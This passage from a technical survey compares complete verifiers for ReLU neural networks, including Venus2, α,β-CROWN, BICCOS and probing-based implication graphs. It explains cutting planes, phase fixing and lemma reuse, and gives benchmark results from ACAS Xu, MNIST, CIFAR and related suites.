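| nnenum | 35 | 12 | 47 |

The time limits probably explain much of the difference from Kouvaros and Lomuscio's results. The competition allowed two minutes per problem for the two-layer network and five for the others, whereas Venus2 had needed ten minutes on average for the six-layer network at radius 0.05. Some competitors had also changed since the earlier experiments. On one unspecified problem, Venus2's answer conflicted with those of other tools. Bak and colleagues treated it as incorrect but noted that it could be right.

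In *Efficient Complete Verification of Neural Networks via Layer-wised Splitting and Refinement*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2022) compared their tool, LayerSAR, with both versions of Venus on 180 ACAS Xu problems. All four tools below solved every problem.

| Verifier | Property 1 (s) | Property 2 (s) | Property 3 (s) | Property 4 (s) | Total (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LayerSAR | 108 | 63 | 11 | 6 | 188 |
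| nnenum | 216 | 109 | 40 | 35 | 400 |
| Venus2 | 111 | 389 | 15 | 12 | 527 |
| Venus | 8,362 | 2,698 | 290 | 3,839 | 15,189 |

Venus2 was 29 times faster than Venus. It was also faster than nnenum on three of the four properties, but not on property 2, which is false for 39 of the 45 networks. Compared with nnenum, Venus2 was therefore better at proving properties than at finding counterexamples.

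Neither Venus nor Venus2 entered the 2025 competition. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* ranks seven tools, with α,β-CROWN first at 1,567 points. nnenum, which had performed much like Venus2 in 2021, came sixth with 740, although it entered only 11 of the 16 regular benchmarks. We cannot infer Venus2's current rank from these results, but α,β-CROWN was already well ahead of Venus2 on the MNIST networks in 2021 and has gained several techniques since.

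### From MILP cuts to bound propagation

Venus and Venus2 are limited mainly by their use of a general MILP solver, which solves many linear programs on CPUs. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification*, note that bound propagation on GPUs can be two to three orders of magnitude faster than an off-the-shelf solver. But they also found hard problems that a MILP solver could finish quickly because its cuts tightened the relaxation.

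GCP-CROWN combines cuts from a MILP solver with α,β-CROWN's search on a graphics processor. The solver generates the cuts with its own branching switched off. GCP-CROWN gives each cut a multiplier and optimises the multipliers during bound propagation, so it can use constraints on any neurons and phase variables without solving a linear program. On one benchmark from the 2021 competition, it proved twice as many properties as the best tool there.

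On large networks, the MILP solver may not produce any cuts before time runs out. Zhou, Brix and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes*, avoid this by deriving cuts from subproblems that α,β-CROWN has already refuted. If no counterexample exists under certain phases, their method, BICCOS, excludes that combination everywhere:

Σδ (neurons assumed active) − Σδ (neurons assumed inactive) ≤ (number assumed active) − 1.

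Suppose α,β-CROWN refutes the subproblem in which n11 and n12 are inactive and n24 is active. The inequality becomes δ24 − δ11 − δ12 ≤ 0, the same cut Venus derived from bounds. But Venus's cuts exclude only phase combinations that no input can produce, while BICCOS can also exclude combinations that some inputs produce, as long as none of those inputs is a counterexample.

BICCOS also shortens its cuts. It scores how much each assumption influenced the refutation and tries to drop the unneeded ones. Each dropped assumption doubles the number of configurations that the cut excludes. Before the main search, BICCOS builds many shallow search trees to collect more cuts, which contain few variables because they are derived from few assumptions.

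## Implication graphs built by probing every neuron

Venus and Venus2 look for dependencies by testing neurons two at a time. Davis and Wu instead build their graph by *probing*, which means assuming a phase for one neuron, recomputing the bounds of the others and recording any phases that follow. Probing takes one pass for each phase of each neuron, so 1,000 unstable neurons require 2,000 passes, whereas testing them two at a time would involve about 500,000 pairs.

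### How probing works

The verifier repeats these steps for both phases of every unstable neuron:

1. Assume that the neuron is in the chosen phase.
2. Recompute the bounds of the other neurons.
3. If the new bounds leave no room for a counterexample, record the opposite phase as a *unit lemma*, a proved statement that the neuron has that phase throughout the problem.
4. Otherwise, find every unstable neuron that the new bounds confine to one phase, and record an edge from the assumed phase to the forced one.
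5. Withdraw the assumption.

The edges form an *implication graph*, which has the same kind of vertices as Venus2's dependency graph. SAT solvers apply the same idea to true/false variables, where step 3 is called failed literal detection.

Step 2 has to be fast because it runs often. In Marabou, Davis and Wu use one DeepPoly pass and a simplex check that stops after 400 steps. In α,β-CROWN, they use a single α-CROWN pass that reuses slopes from the full problem instead of optimising them again. Looser bounds make the verifier miss edges, but every edge it records is valid as long as the bounds are valid.

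Because each pass runs through all later layers, it also finds dependencies that no chain between consecutive layers can express.

### Probing the example network

The table shows the results of probing n11 in the four-neuron network, extended with n23 = 2.5 − ReLU(n11) − ReLU(n12). The verifier treats the assumed phase of n11 as a constraint on the inputs and then applies interval arithmetic.

| Assumption | n12 | n21 | n23 |
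|---|---|---|---|
| none | [−2, 1] | [−1, 2] | [−0.5, 2.5] |
| n11 active | [−2, 0] | [0, 2] | [0.5, 2.5] |
| n11 inactive | [0, 1] | [−1, 0] | [1.5, 2.5] |

The two passes give six edges. If n11 is active, n12 is inactive and n21 and n23 are active. If n11 is inactive, n12 is active, n21 is inactive and n23 is again active.

Probing n23 can produce a unit lemma if the verifier also propagates bounds backwards, as Marabou does. Suppose n23 is inactive. The outputs of n11 and n12 must then add up to at least 2.5. Since these outputs are at most 2 and 1 respectively, n11 must output at least 1.5 and n12 at least 0.5. Both neurons are therefore active, with positive pre-activations. This is impossible because n12's pre-activation is the negative of n11's, so the verifier records that n23 is active.

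### Bounds that hold for both phases

Probing also tightens bounds without assuming anything. Suppose a neuron k has bounds [l₁, u₁] when p is active and [l₂, u₂] when p is inactive. Every input puts p in at least one of these phases, so k always lies within

[min(l₁, l₂), max(u₁, u₂)].

Davis and Wu call this the hull bound. For n23, the two ranges in the table combine to [0.5, 2.5], which proves n23 active without the backward argument. The upper bound on n22, the sum of the two outputs, falls from 3 to its true maximum, 2, because n22 is at most 2 when n11 is active and at most 1 when n11 is inactive.

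The verifier has to take the looser bound on each side. For n12, the tighter lower and upper bounds would both be 0, although n12 ranges from −2 to 1.

Any phase that a union of bounds fixes can also be derived from the graph. The union can prove k active only if k is active in both halves, and the graph then already has an edge to "k active" from each phase of p. If one half is impossible, a unit lemma and one edge give the same result. The union is useful because it also tightens the bounds of neurons that stay unstable, which shrinks their triangle relaxations.

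### The graph as a logical formula

An edge from p to q means "not p, or q", a clause with two literals. The graph is therefore a logical formula, and the verifier can draw conclusions from it without computing more bounds.

- **Chains.** If p forces q and q forces r, then p forces r.
- **Contradictions.** If a chain leads from a phase to its opposite, that phase is impossible and the opposite one is a unit lemma. If another chain leads back, neither phase is possible. No counterexample exists, and the property holds.
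- **Equivalences.** If the edges form a cycle, the phases on it always occur together.

In the example, one cycle runs from "n11 active" to "n12 inactive" to "n21 active" and back. The last step must come from the contrapositive of "n11 inactive → n21 inactive", because a forward pass from n21 yields no implications. A second cycle joins the three opposite phases. A MILP could therefore use one 0/1 variable for all three neurons, leaving only the two configurations that matter. Several of these edges rely on a bound of exactly 0, which is harmless here because inputs with x1 = x2 fit both configurations, but the earlier clash over zero shows that relying on such bounds isn't always safe.

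Deciding whether a formula with two literals per clause has a solution takes time linear in its length, whereas with three literals per clause the problem (3-SAT) is NP-complete. Following edges is also enough to detect every conflict with the phases fixed so far. If this produces no contradiction, each clause either already holds or contains only undecided neurons. The clauses of undecided neurons all belong to the original formula, so they have a solution if the formula does.

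However, the graph contains only implications between pairs of phases, so it misses impossible combinations of three, like those of the neurons with pre-activations x1, x2 and x1 + x2 in the earlier example.

### Lookahead branching

Probing every neuron grew out of *lookahead branching*, a method for choosing splits that Davis and colleagues introduced. Lookahead branching simulates several splits before committing to one. In Marabou, it selects ten candidate neurons, simulates a split on each, simulates a second split in both halves, and scores the results. It does this at the top five levels of the search, where a bad choice affects the most subproblems, and then returns to a faster rule.

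If a split fixes a neurons in one half and b in the other, its score is

ab/(a + b + 1).

A split that fixes nine neurons in one half and one in the other scores about 0.8, while a split that fixes five in each scores about 2.3. The score therefore distinguishes neurons that have the same dependency degree in Venus2. In the earlier chain of ten neurons, splitting on the first fixes nine others in one half and none in the other, which scores 0. Splitting on the fifth fixes five others in one half and four in the other, which scores 2. A drawback is that any split with no effect in one half scores 0, even if it fixes hundreds of neurons in the other.

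The choice of candidates is less clear. Davis and colleagues say their selection rule favours neurons whose phase is most undecided, but their example formula, max(u/l, l/u), is highest for neurons with one bound much closer to zero than the other.

The simulated splits also produce union bounds, which can fix phases permanently. An ablation in Marabou measured how much this helps, using BaBSR as the base branching rule. BaBSR estimates each neuron's effect on the output bound. The NAP benchmark contains properties about patterns of active neurons, and the NN4Sys benchmark contains networks used in computer systems.

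| Configuration | NAP: solved of 235 | Average time (s) | NN4Sys: solved of 120 | Average time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BaBSR alone | 30 | 29.0 | 80 | 127.1 |
| Lookahead without phase fixing | 47 | 3.3 | 80 | 147.6 |
| Lookahead with phase fixing | 47 | 3.7 | 80 | 114.9 |

Phase fixing did not change the number of solved problems, but on NN4Sys it cut the average time by 22 per cent, enough to make lookahead faster than BaBSR alone instead of slower.

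The improvement on NAP came from better splits and depended heavily on the depth setting. In the ablation, changing it from 5 to 4 or 6 reduced the number of solved problems from 47 to 36. Lookahead also slows down easy problems. It increased the time for one NAP query from 0.22 to 2.48 seconds, though it reduced the time for a hard NN4Sys query from 538 to 66 seconds.

### Phase fixing with α-CROWN

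α-CROWN's bounds can become looser after a split, but they are still valid, and so is the union of two valid bounds. The looseness therefore doesn't make phase fixing unsound, contrary to what Davis and colleagues claim.

In the earlier example, CROWN's lower bound on k = ReLU(x) − x + 0.5 drops from 0.5 to −0.4 when the neuron with pre-activation x − 0.9 is inactive. When that neuron is active, x is at least 0.9, so ReLU(x) = x and k is exactly 0.5. The union of the two cases gives k ≥ −0.4, which is true but looser than the original k ≥ 0.5.

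Davis and colleagues claim in their theorem that the union is at least as tight as the old bounds and that a neuron is stable if the union confines it to one phase. The first claim can fail with CROWN, but the second still holds, so a verifier can fix phases safely. Davis and Wu use union bounds in α,β-CROWN, and their proof requires only that the underlying bounds be valid.

### Cuts learned from refuted subproblems

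Probing tests one assumption at a time, while BICCOS and PICID learn larger impossible combinations from subproblems refuted during the search. The first complete ReLU verifiers already used this idea. *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2017) notes that both Reluplex and Planet analysed conflicts to exclude combinations of splits. Ehlers also derived permanently fixed phases from Planet's search.

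A cut that lists every assumption on the path to a refuted subproblem is useless in the rest of the same search tree. For example, if the verifier refutes the case in which p and q are both inactive, the cut requires at least one of them to be active. Every other subproblem already meets this requirement because it lies on the opposite side of one of those splits. Zhou and colleagues identified this problem and designed BICCOS to address it by shortening cuts and sharing them between trees with different splits.

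When BICCOS shortens a cut, it keeps the splits that the bound computation still uses, even if their influence scores are low. It also explores shallow subproblems first during the main search, because their cuts are short from the start.

BICCOS can also combine two cuts to fix a neuron's phase. For two neurons with phase variables δ1 and δ2, the cut δ1 + δ2 ≤ 1 excludes both being active, and δ1 − δ2 ≤ 0 excludes the first being active while the second is inactive. Together they mean the first neuron must be inactive, so δ1 = 0. Adding the two inequalities gives only δ1 ≤ ½, so it helps to reason about phases as well as linear constraints.

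The basic version of BICCOS generated an average of 91 to 169 cuts per hard problem. On the CIFAR-10 network CNN-A-Adv, the average number of subproblems fell from about 63,800 to 18,600. On CNN-A-Mix-4, it rose from about 1,600 to 26,600, but BICCOS also proved more properties there, and the newly solved ones are likely to be hard. Zhou and colleagues also gave their cuts to a MILP solver to compare them with Venus2 on equal terms. The solver was faster with the BICCOS cuts on all four benchmarks tested.

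PICID, as described earlier, keeps only the split assumptions behind a contradiction. In the small example from Isac and colleagues, the network has inputs i1, i2 and i3 between 0 and 1, and two hidden neurons with pre-activations i1 − i2 and 2i2 + i3. Its output o is the second neuron's output minus the first's, and the query asks whether o can be −2 or less. Let a1 and a2 be the amounts by which each neuron's output exceeds its pre-activation. Combining the network's equations gives

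i1 − 3i2 − i3 + a1 − a2 + o = 0.

If the first neuron is active, a1 is 0, so the left-hand side is at most 1 − 2 = −1, a contradiction. Of the bounds used here, only the one on a1 came from a split, so the cut includes only the first neuron, however many other splits the solver had made. A cut like this, with a single phase, is called a unit lemma.

### Using the graph during the search

Davis and Wu combine probing with these cuts. Their method probes every unstable neuron before the search and stores the unit lemmas, edges and later cuts as clauses in a SAT solver. At each subproblem, the SAT solver checks the phases fixed so far against these clauses. If they conflict, the verifier discards the subproblem without computing any bounds. Otherwise, it fixes every other phase that the clauses and the fixed phases together imply.

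The graph misses dependencies that appear only after some phases are fixed. The verifier could probe again inside a subproblem, but the results might depend on that subproblem's split assumptions. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) describes a solver explicitly designed to pass only globally valid lemmas from one subproblem to another.

Davis and Wu therefore probe again only when no split assumptions are in force and the solver has permanently fixed more phases since the last probe. Those phases hold in every counterexample, so anything the verifier deduces from them does too. Venus instead attached the current assumptions to each dependency. This let it learn dependencies deeper in the search tree but made the cuts longer and weaker.

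### Shortening cuts with the graph

Before storing a new cut, the method tries to shorten it in three ways:

1. It removes any phase that the cut's other phases force.
2. If the cut's phases lead to a contradiction in the graph, it keeps only the ones responsible. In a graph of pairs, each chain starts from a single phase, so at most two remain.
3. If neither step settles the matter, it assumes the cut's phases one at a time and recomputes the bounds after each. If the bounds rule out a counterexample after j phases, those j phases become the new cut.

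For example, suppose the verifier refutes a subproblem in which n11 is inactive, n12 is active, n21 is inactive and another neuron m is active. According to the graph, n12 and n21 must take these phases whenever n11 is inactive, so the cut only needs to rule out n11 being inactive while m is active.

The shorter cut excludes only configurations that the longer cut and the graph together already exclude, but it strengthens the linear relaxation. The equivalences make δ12 = 1 − δ11 and δ21 = δ11, so the long inequality, δ12 + δm − δ11 − δ21 ≤ 1, becomes δm ≤ 3δ11. The short one is δm ≤ δ11. The point δ11 = 0.3, δm = 0.6 satisfies the long inequality but violates the short one.

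The second step also finds only contradictions that the stored clauses already contain. The third step can find new ones because it goes back to the network, starting with the phases that tightened bounds most during probing.

A cut that passes through the third step unchanged is not necessarily minimal, although Davis and Wu describe it that way. Suppose the cut contains a, b and c, in that order, and b and c are already impossible together. The step tests a, then a and b, and then all three, so it keeps a even though a is unnecessary.

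### Results in Marabou

Davis and Wu compared Marabou with and without their additions. Both versions used PICID's conflict analysis and had 20 minutes per query. "Proved" means the property holds, and the last two columns cover only proved queries.

| Benchmark | Configuration | Proved | Counterexamples | Timeouts | Average time (s) | Average search states |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | PICID | 99 | 24 | 40 | 142.2 | 1,724 |
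| ACAS Xu | with probing | 124 | 24 | 15 | 75.6 | 795 |
| MNIST | PICID | 102 | 27 | 122 | 12.8 | 16 |
| MNIST | with probing | 137 | 29 | 85 | 37.7 | 13 |
| SafeNLP | PICID | 242 | 596 | 238 | 42.5 | 3,983 |
| SafeNLP | with probing | 266 | 575 | 235 | 25.9 | 2,309 |

The number of proofs rose by 25 per cent on ACAS Xu, 34 per cent on MNIST and 10 per cent on SafeNLP. The averages are harder to compare because each covers a different set of solved queries. On ACAS Xu, the average number of states fell by more than half even though the new average includes 25 additional proofs. On MNIST, the average time tripled, which could reflect harder queries, time spent on probing, or both.

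Probing did not help find counterexamples. On SafeNLP, Marabou found 21 fewer counterexamples with probing, which almost cancelled its 24 extra proofs. Davis and Wu attribute this to chance, because probing changes the order in which Marabou explores subproblems and may delay the one that contains a counterexample. But chance should speed up the search about as often as it slows it down. On ACAS Xu, where both versions found 24 counterexamples, the average time rose from 53 to 116 seconds and the number of states nearly doubled. Average times for counterexamples also rose on the other two benchmarks, but by less. Running an attack before probing, as α,β-CROWN does, would avoid much of this slowdown.

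Probing took less than 0.1 per cent of the total running time on SafeNLP, 2.6 per cent on ACAS Xu and 19.2 per cent on MNIST. The MNIST figure comes largely from a few slow queries, as the median probing time was 38 seconds but the mean was 135 seconds and the maximum 492.

### Results in α,β-CROWN

The gains in α,β-CROWN were smaller. The baseline already used BICCOS, and each benchmark had 200 queries.

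| Benchmark | Proved, before → after | Average time (s) | Average search states | Mean probing time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR CNN-A-Adv | 91 → 92 | 5.1 → 4.3 | 2,447 → 1,583 | 0.18 |
| CIFAR CNN-A-Mix | 88 → 90 | 13.3 → 10.1 | 4,434 → 2,713 | 0.29 |
| CIFAR CNN-B-Adv | 95 → 97 | 17.9 → 16.1 | 9,096 → 2,652 | 4.14 |
| TinyImageNet | 131 → 135 | 31.0 → 30.0 | 1,684 → 1,763 | 2.86 |

In total, the method proved nine more properties, an increase of 2 per cent. An attack found all the counterexamples before the search began, so none were lost.

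On CNN-B-Adv, the number of states fell by 71 per cent but the average time by only 10 per cent, partly because probing took four seconds of an 18-second run. Probing is still fast on a graphics processor. The network has about 2,300 unstable neurons, so each of the roughly 4,600 probes took less than a millisecond on average.

α,β-CROWN already solved most of the queries, and BICCOS had already extracted much of the information that the graph can provide, so the small gains in proofs do not mean that the graph is weak. The remaining timeouts may also include properties that cannot be proved because they are false, but whose counterexamples the attack missed.

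### How often each deduction succeeds

Davis and Wu do not report how many unit lemmas or edges they found, or how many neurons these fixed. The closest available figures are the counts below for individual techniques, each averaged over the queries on which that technique ran.

| Benchmark | Neurons probed | Bounds tightened by unions | Subproblems checked against the graph | Discarded | Cuts tried | Shortened |
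|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 182 | 733 | 729 | 8.0 | 18.5 | 17.7 |
| MNIST | 353 | 1,022 | 854 | 6.7 | 15.5 | 14.4 |
| SafeNLP | 105 | 3 | 211 | 1.5 | 27.3 | 26.3 |
| CIFAR CNN-A-Adv | 863 | 214 | 796 | 46.6 | 364 | 81 |
| CIFAR CNN-A-Mix | 1,239 | 321 | 1,673 | 63.5 | 293 | 86 |
| CIFAR CNN-B-Adv | 2,286 | 721 | 5,279 | 88.5 | 325 | 51 |
| TinyImageNet | 1,700 | 590 | 1,040 | 69.4 | 271 | 128 |

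Tightening a neuron's bounds does not necessarily fix its phase, because most tightened ranges may still include zero. The counts of improved bounds probably also include repeats. On ACAS Xu, the 182 neurons have only 364 upper and lower bounds, so the 733 improvements must include either several for the same bound or some for other variables.

The SAT solver discarded only about 1 per cent of subproblems in Marabou and 2 to 7 per cent in α,β-CROWN. These percentages don't measure how much work it saved, because a discarded subproblem might have needed thousands of further splits, or the next bound computation might have refuted it anyway. The table also leaves out the phases that the graph fixed in the remaining subproblems, which may have been the most useful result.

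Shortening succeeded on more than 90 per cent of cuts in Marabou, compared with 16 to 47 per cent in α,β-CROWN. But it ran on only 27 of Marabou's 163 ACAS Xu queries and 16 of its 251 MNIST queries, so it can't explain most of the 35 extra MNIST proofs.

SafeNLP is the most puzzling case because Marabou proved 24 more properties even though, on average, unions tightened just three bounds per query and the graph discarded 1.5 subproblems. The extra proofs could come from the shortened cuts or from the phases fixed through the graph. Davis and Wu did not switch the techniques off one at a time, so their results don't show which ones matter.

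### Reusing lemmas for another query

Verifiers often answer many similar queries about one network. To find the largest perturbation that an image can withstand, for example, a verifier tests a series of radii. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* gives a sufficient condition for carrying a cut from one query to another:

- The network is the same.
- The new input region lies inside the old one.
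- Every output that would violate the new property would also have violated the old one.

Any counterexample to the new query with the excluded phases would also be a counterexample to the old query with those phases, and the cut shows that none exists. The same argument covers unit lemmas, edges and union bounds.

The four-neuron network shows why the third condition is needed. While proving y2 − y1 < 1.2, the verifier deduced that n12 is active in any counterexample. It can reuse this lemma to prove y2 − y1 < 1.3, because any counterexample to that property is also a counterexample to the first. It can't reuse the lemma for y1 < 1.5, because the counterexample x1 = 1, x2 = −1 makes n12 inactive. By contrast, "n11 active → n12 inactive" follows from the input region alone, so it can be reused for any property on that region or part of it.

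Davis and Wu describe their lemmas as facts about the network and its input region, independent of the query. This is true only if the verifier probes without using the property, but their definition allows it to use the property. A verifier that reuses lemmas across queries should record which ones depended on the property.

The experiments in *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* reused cuts in Marabou for three tasks:

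| Task | Result without reuse | Result with reuse | Cuts recorded | Prunings and forced phases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest safe radius for MNIST images | 160 of 1,000 solved, 316 s | 185 solved, 234 s | 107 | 8.2 |
| Splitting the input region of a spacecraft-docking query | 489 of 491 solved, 84 s | 491 solved, 44 s | 7.9 | 1.7 |
| Finding the pixels that determine a traffic-sign label | 848.5 pixels | 844.2 pixels | 92 | 2.3 |

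The averages in the last two columns show that reused cuts rarely took effect. A single pruning near the top of a search tree can save a lot of time, which may be why so few prunings made input splitting almost twice as fast. The third task hardly benefited, and its figures cover only the 70 of 1,000 images that had cuts to reuse.

The order of the queries also affects which cuts can be reused. A search for the largest safe radius moves up and down, and each query can reuse cuts only from earlier queries with larger radii. The implementation stored cuts without minimising them, and shorter cuts might take effect more often.

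Davis and Wu suggest carrying the whole implication graph from one query to the next, but have not tested this. An inherited graph would remain valid on a smaller region but would be incomplete, because shrinking the region creates new dependencies. The verifier would have to probe again to find those, but it could skip every neuron the inherited lemmas had already fixed.
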